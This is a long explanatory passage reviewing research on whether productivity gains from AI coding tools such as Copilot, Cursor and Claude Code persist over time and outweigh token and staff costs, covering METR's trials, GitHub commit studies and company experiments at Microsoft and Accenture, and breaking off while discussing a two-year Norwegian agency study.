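# Do Productivity Gains from Generative AI in Software Work Last, and Do They Exceed the Running Costs?

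## What are AI coding tools, and what would lasting net value mean?

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code, to write, change or test software. GitHub, the dominant website for storing and sharing code, launched the first widely adopted one, Copilot, in June 2022. It finished lines of code as a programmer typed them. The tools of 2025 and 2026 accept a request in plain English and carry out the whole task. Over the same period, many suppliers moved from a flat monthly fee to charging by use, so a firm's costs now rise with the amount of work it gives the tools. Whether the tools are worth their cost depends on how much they increase developers' output of useful software, how long the increase lasts, and how much the firm spends in total to get it.

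### From request to release

Suppose a customer of a small invoicing program complains that it prints dates in the American order. Someone on the team records the complaint as an issue, an entry in a shared task list, and after some discussion a developer takes it on. She starts a branch, a separate version of the code where she can work without disturbing anyone else. She finds the files that format dates, edits them, and adds a test, a short piece of code that checks whether a date prints correctly.

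She saves her work in commits as she goes. A commit is a bundle of related changes with a short description, and the team can later undo it as a unit. GitHub advises developers to make each commit "an isolated, complete change", so she might put the new date format in one and the test in another.

Then she opens a pull request so that her colleagues can review the proposed changes. They comment on particular lines and ask for alterations, while automated checks run the project's tests. She responds with further commits. If somebody else has changed the same lines in the meantime, she also has to reconcile the two versions. Once a reviewer approves, she merges her branch into the main code.

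The customer cannot use the change until someone packages the main code, probably along with dozens of other merged changes, into a release. GitHub's *About releases* describes a release as a deployable version that a wider audience can download and use.

### Three generations of tools

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) sorts the tools by how much of this sequence they take over. Autocomplete takes over the least. The developer types the name of a new date function, the tool proposes the next lines, and she accepts or rejects them. She still chooses the files and writes the commits, and the review process does not change.

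Suppliers began selling coding agents in early 2025. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it search a project, edit several files, run tests, read error messages and try again. Some agents work alongside the developer, who describes the task, watches, approves the edits and remains responsible for getting the result into the main code. Cursor and Copilot's agent mode work this way inside the code editor, while Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, runs from a command line.

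Other agents work alone. In May 2025 GitHub introduced a version of Copilot to which a developer can assign an issue. The agent runs in the cloud, where it finds the relevant code, changes it, runs the tests and puts its commits in a draft pull request. It then notifies the developer, who starts her own work on the change by reviewing it. OpenAI's Codex does much the same from OpenAI's website. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, people still handle the release whichever tool they use.

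The line between the two sorts of agent is blurry because Claude Code and Codex can work as either. The difference lies in the size of the task and how closely someone supervises it. This complicates research, since researchers often have to infer from traces which tool a developer used. Demirer and colleagues identify Codex users by pull requests from branches with names beginning "codex/", and Claude Code users by a settings file called CLAUDE.md. Developers who leave no such public trace can look like non-users.

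### Tokens, and why agents use so many

A language model handles text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and suppliers usually bill by the token. Suppliers pay for both training and inference. Training is the long computation that produces the model. Its cost comes before there are any customers and doesn't depend on how many there are later. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request, and every request adds to its cost. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* explains the company's token prices as a charge for time on the chips that run the model. Those chips can take in a long request in one phase, but they produce the answer one token at a time, so Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

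A simple chat reply takes one request to the model. An agent makes a new request after every step, and each request carries the whole conversation so far. In Anthropic's example, fixing a single failing test takes five requests, one each to read the test, read the file under test, make an edit, run the tests and write a summary.

If, to use invented numbers, the first request holds 20,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000, the five requests carry 20,000, 22,000, 24,000, 26,000 and 28,000 tokens, or 120,000 in all. A job of forty requests would carry 2.36 million, nearly twenty times the tokens for eight times the requests. In general, *n* requests that start from a context of *C* tokens and add *d* tokens a step send *nC + dn(n−1)/2* input tokens, so the second term makes up most of the total in long jobs.

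Suppliers reduce the cost of re-reading with caching. The server keeps its work on the part of the conversation it has already processed, and Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse it. This lowers the bill but not the number of tokens the model processes, according to *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making agents more efficient. In the forty-request job, re-reading the old text at a tenth of the price still costs more than reading the new text at full price.

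In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with eight models on 500 real software issues, four times each. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical multi-round chat about code. The chats came from a 2023 collection, and the ratio would probably be smaller against a current chat model that reasons at length before it answers. Part of the gap comes from the agent having to explore the code. In the runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent spent about 30% of its rounds searching and reading code, and another 17% checking the result. Developers can also run several agents as a team, each with its own conversation. Anthropic estimates that a team uses about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session when the agents plan their work before acting.

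### What counts as output

Software has no natural unit, and researchers have never agreed on how to measure a developer's productivity, so they count whatever the version-control system records.

Lines of code are the most fine-grained measure, but they capture only how much text changed, not whether it was needed. AI agents tend to write wordier code than people do, and a developer who replaces 500 lines with 50 may have done especially valuable work. A few very large changes can also greatly inflate the average. Before adopting autocomplete, the developers Demirer and colleagues studied changed about 42,000 lines a week on average, while the median was about 2,200.

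A commit comes closer to a unit of work, and active developers commit often enough for researchers to track output weekly. But developers decide how big a commit is, so the date fix could be one commit or three, and a tool that makes committing easier can raise the count without any more work getting done. Merged pull requests, the most common measure, have usually passed review, but they range from a corrected typo to an entire feature. Counting them also leaves out the reviewer's time, which matters a good deal when the tools produce more for reviewers to read.

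Releases are the closest of these measures to what customers receive, and the hardest to study. Most developers make no releases in a given week. Demirer and colleagues measure each developer's change against their own earlier average, so they had to drop everyone with no earlier releases, which was most of their sample. A release may contain a single fix or a year's work, and many web services update continuously without numbered releases.

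Demirer and colleagues also cover only the main branch of public projects, so they miss work on private company code and on abandoned branches. None of the four counts measures whether anybody used the software.

### Comparing adopters with everyone else

Developers who take up a new tool differ from those who do not, and output also moves with deadlines and seasons. Difference-in-differences is the usual way to deal with both. Take an invented firm where some developers adopt an agent in March, and count each group's merged pull requests per person per month:

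| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10 | 16 | +6 |
| Non-adopters | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The adopters' output rose by 6 pull requests a month, but the firm had a busy spring, and output also rose by 3 among people without the agent. Afterwards the adopters were 7 ahead of the other group, but they had been 4 ahead before they started using the agent. Difference-in-differences subtracts the other group's rise from the adopters' rise, which gives 6 − 3 = 3 extra pull requests a month.

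The answer depends on an assumption called parallel trends. *Two-stage differences in differences* (2022), a methods paper, defines it to mean that, without the treatment, the treated group would have changed by the same amount as the untreated group. The assumption fails if, for example, people adopt the agent because a big project is about to start. Demirer and colleagues try to guard against this by pairing each adopter with a developer who had a similar record over the previous twelve weeks and also opened a pull request on the matching date. They take the comparison developer's figures from exactly one year earlier, because someone who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. Researchers also check whether the two groups followed similar trends before adoption. Similar trends support the assumption but cannot prove that the groups would have continued to match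 without the treatment.

The estimate also depends on whether the busy spring is assumed to have raised everyone's output by the same amount or by the same proportion. If it raised everyone's output by half, rather than by 3, the adopters would have reached 15 without the agent, and the agent's contribution would shrink to 1. Demirer and colleagues measure proportional changes and average them across people. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, a gain of 100%, and another goes from 100 to 110, a gain of 10%, their average gain is 55%, although their combined output has risen by only 11%. Large percentage gains in this literature often partly reflect people who started with very little output.

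### Fade, hold or grow

A single "after" column doesn't show whether the gain lasts. Suppose that six months later the non-adopters are still at 9, so the adopters would have been at 13 without the agent. If the adopters are at 13, the gain has disappeared. If they are at 16, it has held, and if they are at 19, it has doubled.

The usual reason to expect the gains to fade is the novelty effect, in which activity rises because something is new and falls back as people get used to it. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a Microsoft experiment that replaced the Outlook.com button on the msn.com home page with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank day by day. The researchers concluded that confused users had kept clicking in the hope that the button would work as it used to, and Microsoft stopped the experiment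 early. A developer with a new agent may likewise spend two weeks generating things she would never otherwise have built, then return to her normal work. Her output can also fall back because she adopted the agent during a busy period that has since ended.

A gain holds steady if the tool saves about as much effort per task in the twelfth month as in the second. Autocomplete that saves typing is the simplest case, since users have little to master or tire of.

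Productivity gains can keep growing only if something keeps improving. Sadeghi and colleagues use "primacy" to mean engagement that builds as people take an innovation into regular use. With coding agents, people could learn which tasks to hand over and how to describe them, or a team could reorganize its reviews around the new flow of code. The supplier may also replace the model with a better one, which raises output even for people who have learned nothing. A rising trend in output therefore does not show whether people adapted or the model improved.

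A gain persists if researchers can still measure it against a comparison group months after adoption. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that in long studies, the users with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal ones, so the average among remaining users can rise even if no individual improves.

### Whose gain, and whose cost

An AI coding tool could produce a lasting rise in merged pull requests and still lose money. Net value is the value of the extra output minus the tool bill, the cost of the staff time the tool takes up, and the later cost of repairing or reworking the code. Staff time includes learning the tool, writing its instructions and reviewing its output. Learning comes early, the bill comes every month, and rework may not show up for a year, so a calculation covering only the first quarter would include the training but miss the rework. If the gain fades but developers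 keep using the tool, the company still has to pay the bill.

The buyer's account can also differ from society's. The buyer counts the price it pays and the benefit it receives, while society's account includes everyone's resource use and benefits. If a supplier charges less than it spends on inference and training, the buyer pays only part of the cost and the supplier's investors cover the rest. If the invoicing firm's better date handling wins customers from a rival, its revenue rises, but much of that is the rival's loss. Society's gain is the improvement in the software that customers end up using. The buyer's account can also understate the benefit to society. A volunteer who uses an agent to improve free software pays for the tokens herself, and the people who download the program get the benefit.

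## How much do controlled trials say developers gain?

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a tool. The two groups differ only by chance at the start, so the group without the tool provides an estimate of how the other group would have done without it. But the trials that timed developers at work have mostly been small and short.

The best-known early trial, reported in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), tested Copilot in May and June 2022, just before it went on general sale. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers to write a toy HTTP server, a program that answers requests for web pages. They gave Copilot to 45 of them, chosen at random, and let all 95 search the web as usual. Thirty-five people in each group finished, meaning their program passed twelve automatic tests. Their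 average time was 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is a 55.8% cut in time, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) of 21% to 89%. Taking 56% less time means working at more than twice the speed, so the common description "56% faster" understates the result.

The task was small, participants started almost from scratch, and language models have probably seen many similar programs in training. Peng and colleagues also paid participants more for finishing faster, from $20 up to $160, and did not assess the code beyond the tests. Three of the four authors worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The result is therefore a poor guide to a developer's ordinary week, but it shows that autocomplete could save a great deal of time on a suitable task.

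### METR's 2025 trial

Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wanted a trial with real work and an outcome that AI could not inflate. Earlier trials had used set exercises or, like the company field experiments of Cui and colleagues, counted pull requests. AI could inflate that count because pull requests can be of any size.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, paid 16 open-source developers $150 an hour to work on projects they already knew. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were large and old, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for accepting changes.

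The developers listed real issues from these projects, splitting any that would take more than two hours where they could. They forecast how long each issue would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest models at the time. On the other issues they used no generative AI, including autocomplete. They sent every change to review as usual and reported the time they spent before and after review.

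The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and took 19% longer when they could use AI. The raw averages differed by 34%, but random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the 19% estimate adjusts for this.

The developers had forecast that AI would save them 24% of their time, cutting a task that takes an hour without AI to about 46 minutes. After the study, they believed they had saved 20%, which would mean about 48 minutes, but they had actually needed about 71. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers were fairly good at judging which tasks would be long and which short, but they misjudged how AI affected the time they needed.

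The researchers labeled what developers were doing in 84 hours of usable screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing instructions for the model, waiting for it and checking its output, and slightly more doing nothing visible on screen. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may well have made the time seem shorter.

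Much of the AI's code was also not good enough for these projects. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and had often read and tested a suggestion before rejecting it. More than half said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Developers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone who has maintained a program for five years knows that a strange-looking line has to stay because older versions depend on it, but that information is usually not available to the model.

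Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and could not settle the other ten. One of the unsettled explanations is that the developers needed more practice. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but the slowdown was similar among those who had. Another is that they did more within each task, since with AI they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour a task was forecast to take. Some of that extra code may have been useful. But developers who said AI had widened their tasks slowed down less than the others, which would be surprising if extra work were the cause.

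With only 16 people, these comparisons within the group are all weak evidence. The researchers thought AI might still speed up work on unfamiliar code or small new programs, and the 2022 freelancers were writing a small new program.

### The follow-up and its missing developers

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were taking up agents such as Claude Code and Codex. When Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported on it in February 2026, they called their own data an unreliable signal. Ten of the original developers had returned and 47 new ones had joined, some from smaller and younger projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks, this time for $50 an hour. METR (2026) compared the new estimates with the old one:

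| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Developers in both follow-up groups saved time on average, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR was more concerned about which developers had taken part and which tasks they had included.

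More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. Those who expect the most from AI are the most likely to refuse. If their expectations are right, the trial missed the biggest gains and its estimates are too low. The cut in pay probably drove away more of these developers.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they had left out some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them by hand. One left out any job that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. In an invented example, a developer has one such job and three ordinary ones that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. AI would cut her total time from 26 hours to 7.4, or by 72%. If she submitted only the three ordinary jobs, the researchers would measure a cut of 10%. This bias also makes the estimates too low.

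Some developers did not finish all the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, work without AI would look faster than it is, and the measured advantage of AI would again be too small.

Agents also made tasks harder to time. Developers often turn to other work while an agent runs. If they report the whole stretch, they include time spent on that other work, and AI looks slower than it is. If they report only the minutes they spent instructing the agent and checking its output, they may leave out time lost to switching between tasks, which would make AI look faster than it is. Differences in quality could also bias the estimate in either direction. Some developers said their finished work differed with AI, for instance in how many tests they wrote, and a count of hours doesn't reflect extra tests or worse code.

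METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, and larger in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considered its data very weak evidence of how much larger. The case for a larger speedup is strongest for the tasks that developers chose not to submit, because they described the hours at stake. It is weaker for the developers who chose not to take part, because the 2025 trial showed that experienced developers can be very wrong about their own gains. Reluctance to work without AI doesn't prove that it makes developers faster, since many in the 2025 trial kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down on average.

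### Speed and value

Without AI, the developer might never have done the 20-hour job. In that case, AI gave her something she considered worth 2 hours of her time but not 20, rather than saving her 18 hours.

METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who works an eight-hour day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still divides her day evenly between the two, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests. Her old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a 33% productivity gain. Her new day's work would have taken twelve hours without AI, which is a 50% gain. The rise in the value of her work lies between these figures. If value is the square root of the number of documents multiplied by the number of pull requests, so that each is worth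 more when she has more of the other, it rises by 41%.

The three figures differ more when AI gives a larger speedup on one kind of work. In METR's other example, a pull request that used to take five hours now takes one. The gain is 67% on the mix of tasks developers did before AI and 200% on the mix they do now, while the value of their work rises by 124%. METR uses "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people do only because AI has made it quick. Placing the value gain between the other two figures assumes that people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly, which the 2025 trial gives reason to doubt.

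METR (2026) surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. On one wording, respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027.

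These are people's impressions, from an unusual group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, compared with a much larger share of its own staff and their contacts. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold rise in value on two or more questions. METR examined public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep the tools for a month, but METR put little weight on this, partly because it had to estimate the salaries.

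Subtracting a standard amount for exaggeration would not reliably correct developers' own estimates of their gains. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their gain by about 40 percentage points, while the freelancers studied by Peng and colleagues underestimated theirs, guessing 35% when the measured figure was 56%. The size and even the direction of the error seem to depend on the work.

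### Estimates without a no-AI group

Because fewer developers are willing to work without AI, METR's researchers have tried other approaches. Kwa (July 2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output does not rise in proportion to code, because researchers also have to think, plan and interpret results. Kwa therefore used the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula, to estimate the overall gain as *M^β*, where *M* is the factor by which code output rose and *β* is the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times, assuming that AI speeds up only coding.

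Writing eight times as many lines may not mean producing eight times as much useful code. Ten developers in the 2025 trial had finished tasks both with and without access to AI, and Kwa estimated that they wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by 1.83 times, the middle of that range, the overall gain falls to around 2 times. Kwa's formula also relies on researchers dividing their time sensibly, but he concedes that some may write more code because it has become fun. He settled on an overall gain of about 2.5 times, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

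METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much closer access to the company. After eleven weeks of work, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. The pace of research at a leading lab is also a very different measure from the output of a developer at an ordinary firm.

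METR returned to random assignment at the end of November, but no group worked without AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had to make the same script for further training a model run faster. They were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. A fixed task keeps participants from holding back the jobs they dread doing by hand, and nobody has to give up AI.

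### What a short trial can say about a lasting gain

Peng and colleagues timed one task that took an hour or two, so their result cannot distinguish a lasting gain from a novelty effect. METR's 2025 trial ran from February to June and randomized tasks throughout, which allowed comparisons of each developer's work with and without AI over several months. The researchers saw no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so the slowdown did not quickly disappear with practice, although 16 developers are too few to reveal a gradual trend.

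Assigning AI task by task also hides some slow effects. If AI-written code from February makes a project harder to work on in May, it delays May's tasks whether or not the developer uses AI on them, so comparing the two groups of tasks doesn't show the delay. The same is true if a developer gradually comes to understand her own code less because AI writes so much of it. To detect such effects, researchers would have to assign some developers or teams to work entirely without AI for a year. That would probably be difficult, since METR struggled to find people who would give it up for half their tasks.

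Comparing one model with another does not fill the gap, because it does not measure how fast people work without AI. If people with Opus 4.6 worked at 0.8 times their unaided speed, they would work at 1.44 times that speed with Fable 5. If Opus 4.6 instead doubled their speed, Fable 5 would make them 3.6 times as fast as they are unaided. The November result fits both cases, and a firm deciding whether to keep paying for the tools would want to know which is true. Researchers who want to track the gain over months therefore have to use company and GitHub records.

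## Does the early rise in output fade after the first weeks?

The largest of these records covers more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Demirer and colleagues followed their weekly commits for 30 weeks after they first used an AI tool and compared them with matched developers from a year earlier. Commits jumped in the week of adoption, by 87% for autocomplete, 259% for agents working alongside the developer and 554% for agents working alone. Those jumps did not last, but a good part of the rise did:

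| Rise in weekly commits | Weeks 1–10 | Weeks 11–20 | Weeks 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 61% | 40% | 36% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 115% | 90% | 109% |
| Agents working alone | 85% | 44% | 34% |

By the last ten weeks, the gain from autocomplete was a little over half its early size, though the final drop from 40% to 36% could be due to chance. The gain from agents working alone was two-fifths of its early size. The gain from agents working alongside the developer dipped and then recovered, but that average combines tools with very different results. With Claude Code, the gain in commits was 186% in the first ten weeks, 140% in the next ten and 199% in the last ten. With Copilot's agent mode, it fell from 107% to 51% and then to 43%. The difference may come from the tools or from the people who chose them. Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the two, though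 they attribute the late recovery mainly to stronger models.

The figures for agents working alone have no comparison group. Developers had no commits from such an agent before adopting one, so the researchers counted the agent's commits as a share of the developer's former weekly total. That share does not show how much of the agent's work the developer would otherwise have done. But the same developers' other commits also rose, so the agents were not just replacing those commits.

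The three columns also cover somewhat different people. The analysis of agents stops around the start of February 2026, so someone who adopted one in December contributes only about six weeks of data, and only people who adopted one by early September could appear in weeks 21–30. Early adopters may well be keener or more skilled than later ones. But the dip and recovery with Claude Code also appear among people who adopted it within three weeks of its release, so the changing sample cannot be the whole explanation.

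Demirer and colleagues sorted people into four equal groups by their earlier activity and found that the least active gained the most. In weeks 21–30, autocomplete raised commits by 85% in the least active group and 21% in the most active. For agents working alongside the developer, the figures were 217% and 62%, and for agents working alone they were 105% and 7%. Employers care about total output, and the most active quarter makes at least two-thirds of all commits. Weighting each group's gain by its usual number of commits gives a rise in total commits of roughly 23% for autocomplete, 70% for agents alongside and 11% for agents alone. The first two gains are still large, but the 11% for agents alone is a third of the headline figure.

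### The same test on tools without AI

Some of the rise may come from people adopting a tool just as a busy period begins. Demirer and colleagues date adoption of Codex and Claude Code by the first public trace, so every adopter has some activity in the first week. Their comparison developers were also active on the matching date, but opening a pull request may be a weaker sign of a busy month ahead than adopting a new tool.

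To see how much this matters, the researchers ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription that added collaboration and computing features in 2022. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run. Its users put a file called Dockerfile in the project, so the researchers dated its adoption by that file, as they did with Claude Code's settings file.

Commits rose by 137% in the first week of GitHub Pro and by 413% in the first week of Docker. Docker's rise was larger than the 259% for agents working alongside the developer. Most of the rise for both tools was gone within about five weeks, and by weeks 21–30 GitHub Pro users made 14% more commits than their matches and Docker users 23% more. A large first-week rise is therefore very weak evidence that a tool makes people more productive, and a company that judges a pilot on its first month will probably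 overrate the tool.

The later weeks are more informative. Docker probably does help developers, so Demirer and colleagues treat the 23% estimate for Docker as the most that adopting a tool during a busy period could add to the estimates for tools like Claude Code. Subtracting this from the 109% for agents working alongside the developer still leaves a gain of about 86%.

The case for autocomplete is weaker. GitHub Pro is the better comparison, because the researchers dated the start of both from subscription records in 2022. They read the 14% estimate for GitHub Pro as no lasting effect, since its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 10.9 points. But with fewer than 1,200 subscribers in the test, the true figure could be anywhere from about −7% to +36%, and the top of that range equals the estimated gain from autocomplete. Taken alone, the placebo test cannot rule out that people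 who bought Copilot in 2022 were simply entering a busier half-year.

### Random assignment in three companies

There is better evidence on this for autocomplete. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, analyzes experiments that Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer ran with Copilot when it offered only code completion. The experiments covered 4,867 developers in total, and a random subset of them got access first.

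Across the three experiments, Copilot raised completed tasks, measured by pull requests, by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points. The true effect could plausibly be from about 6% to 46%. That range includes both the 36% that Demirer and colleagues estimate for commits in weeks 21–30 and the 23% from weighting by activity.

The range is so wide partly because many developers ignored the offer. Microsoft sent a simple email, and only 44% of developers with access to Copilot had adopted it after 29 weeks, many of them near the end. Accenture trained developers and had managers encourage them, and 62% adopted it within 21 weeks. Cui and colleagues therefore separate the effect of being offered Copilot from the effect of using it. Microsoft's offer raised pull requests by 3.9%. Adjusted for the small share who had adopted it, that implies a gain of about 22% for those who used it. Neither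 figure is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own.

Cui and colleagues also split the results at three months of use, and estimated each period in two ways, first with difference-in-differences and then using only the random assignment:

| Rise from Copilot | First three months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, difference-in-differences | 2% | 11% |
| Pull requests, random assignment | 32% | 32% |
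| Commits, difference-in-differences | 4% | 7% |
| Commits, random assignment | 29% | 15% |

The gain grew under the first method, which would fit people learning to use the tool. The second method uses randomization to avoid bias from who chooses to adopt, but it is far less precise. Its later estimate for pull requests has a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the data are consistent with anything from a loss to a 75% gain. Its later estimate for commits is half the earlier one, which could also be noise. The randomized results show no clear sign of fading, but they could easily have missed a moderate fade.

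The companies' decisions limited how long researchers could compare developers with and without Copilot. Some Microsoft teams working on AI products asked for Copilot, so the company opened it to the control group earlier than planned. Accenture abandoned a separate experiment in April 2023 after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the 204 developers who remained, pull requests were 39% lower with Copilot, with a standard error of 37 percentage points, and the usage records were incomplete. Cui and colleagues report this experiment in an appendix and exclude it from their 26% estimate.

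### Smaller gains or fewer users

An average gain can fade because the tool helps each user less, or because people stop using it. Suppose 100 developers adopt an agent and each produces 30% more, but six months later the average gain is 15%. All 100 might still use the agent and each get half the former benefit, or 50 might have stopped using it while the other 50 still gain 30%. The average is the share of developers still using the agent multiplied by the gain for each of them, so it is 15% in both cases.

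A firm that pays by use would care a lot whether the gain fades because developers stop using the agent or because they benefit less from it. If half the developers have stopped, the bill has fallen along with the benefit, and the agent is worth as much as before for each remaining user. If everyone uses it as much as before but gains half as much, the firm is paying the same for half the benefit. A firm that pays a flat fee for each developer saves money in the first case only if it notices the unused licenses and cancels them.

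Sadeghi and colleagues' warning about loyal users applies here too, since *g* can rise as *r* falls. If the 50 who left had been gaining 10% and the 50 who stayed 50%, the average gain among current users would rise from 30% to 50% even if no one's own gain changed.

Demirer and colleagues cannot separate the two effects for most of their tools. They observe when someone first used Claude Code but not whether she used it the following month, so people who tried it once remain in the average. That makes the 199% in weeks 21–30 more impressive. Another of their rules may inflate the estimate. They drop the weeks after a developer's last commit because they can't tell whether she has stopped working or only left GitHub. They apply the same rule to the comparison developers, but if people who try an agent are more likely to have a burst of activity and then stop committing, the estimate will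 miss that drop.

### Microsoft's command-line rollout

Company records can show who is still using a tool. In early 2026, Microsoft let its engineers use two command-line agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of these engineers until the end of April. They had already had Copilot in their code editors for years, so the study measures what the new agents added to older AI tools.

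To measure output, the researchers took engineers who used either agent in the week of January 5 and had merged at least two pull requests in the previous four weeks. They also sampled people who never used either agent and divided them into ten groups. They fitted a statistical model to 461 days of records to estimate how the adopters' daily merged pull requests had moved with those of the ten groups, then used it to predict how many the adopters would have merged after January 5 without the agents. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

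The researchers checked the method by applying it as if the rollout had happened on October 6, 2025, when there should have been no effect. The estimated change was −1.1%, with an interval of −10.6% to +8.6%. This makes it unlikely that the adopters were already pulling ahead during the autumn, but it does not rule out that some of them started a busier project in January.

The gain was 29% in February (interval 18% to 44%) and 20% in March and April (7% to 36%). Murphy-Hill and colleagues conclude that it did not fade, whereas in He and colleagues' study of the Cursor editor the gain had gone by the third month. The two intervals overlap a great deal, so the drop could be chance, but a real drop of a third or more is also possible. A gain did remain in the third and fourth months, well after the five weeks in which the placebo spikes on GitHub died away. Because the researchers fixed the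 group in January, engineers who later lost interest still count, so this gain survived both kinds of fading for four months.

In a second analysis, Murphy-Hill and colleagues compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they used none, and 50% more when they used one on five or more days. The researchers call this an association, because engineers may use agents most in weeks when their tasks suit them. A week of leave would also count as a week with no agent and no pull requests. The gain was 25% in weeks with Copilot CLI and 11% in weeks with Claude Code, which surprised the researchers because developers elsewhere tended to prefer Claude Code. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

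The study's evidence on who kept using the agents covers only Copilot CLI users who had no access to Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted engineers as staying if they used the tool on at least 5 of the 14 days after first opening it. They report the results as odds. If half of one group stayed, for example, 31% higher odds would mean that 57% of another group did.

Colleagues' use of the tool was linked more strongly to whether engineers tried it than to whether they kept using it. Where more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as where none did, but the odds of staying with it were only 66% higher. Engineers who merged the most code before the rollout were more likely to try the tool, and their odds of staying with it were 31% higher. People who had used Copilot in their editors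 had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new tool, but 12% to 15% lower odds of staying with it. Because they could return to Copilot, some of those who left may have kept much of their earlier gain from AI.

Seniority and years at the company made little difference to who kept using the tool. Two weeks is very early to measure continued use. The figures separate people who adopted the tool from people who opened it once, but cannot show how many gave up in the third month. Engineers may also stop because the company withdraws the tool. Shortly after the study period, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw Claude Code licenses from most engineers within about a month and move them to Copilot CLI.

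### Two-year records

Two studies that followed developers for two years had less encouraging results. *Developer Productivity With and Without GitHub Copilot* (Stray, Brandtzæg and colleagues, 2025) examined NAV IT, the technology division of a large Norwegian public agency, which gave Copilot to 100 volunteers in September 2023. The study compared 25 Copilot users with 14 non-users from a year before that date to a year after it, using 26,317 commits to the agency's public projects.

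The users' commits did not change significantly, and there was no visible jump when Copilot arrived. Users added an average of 200 lines of code a week in the second year, up from 188, while non-users went from about 80 to about 70. The difference-in-differences estimate of Copilot's effect is therefore about 22 extra lines a week, roughly 12% of what users had been adding. With only 39 people, a gain of that size, or a somewhat larger one, would be hard to tell from chance. The study is therefore evidence against a doubling of output, but only weak evidence against the modest gains that other researchers found for autocomplete.

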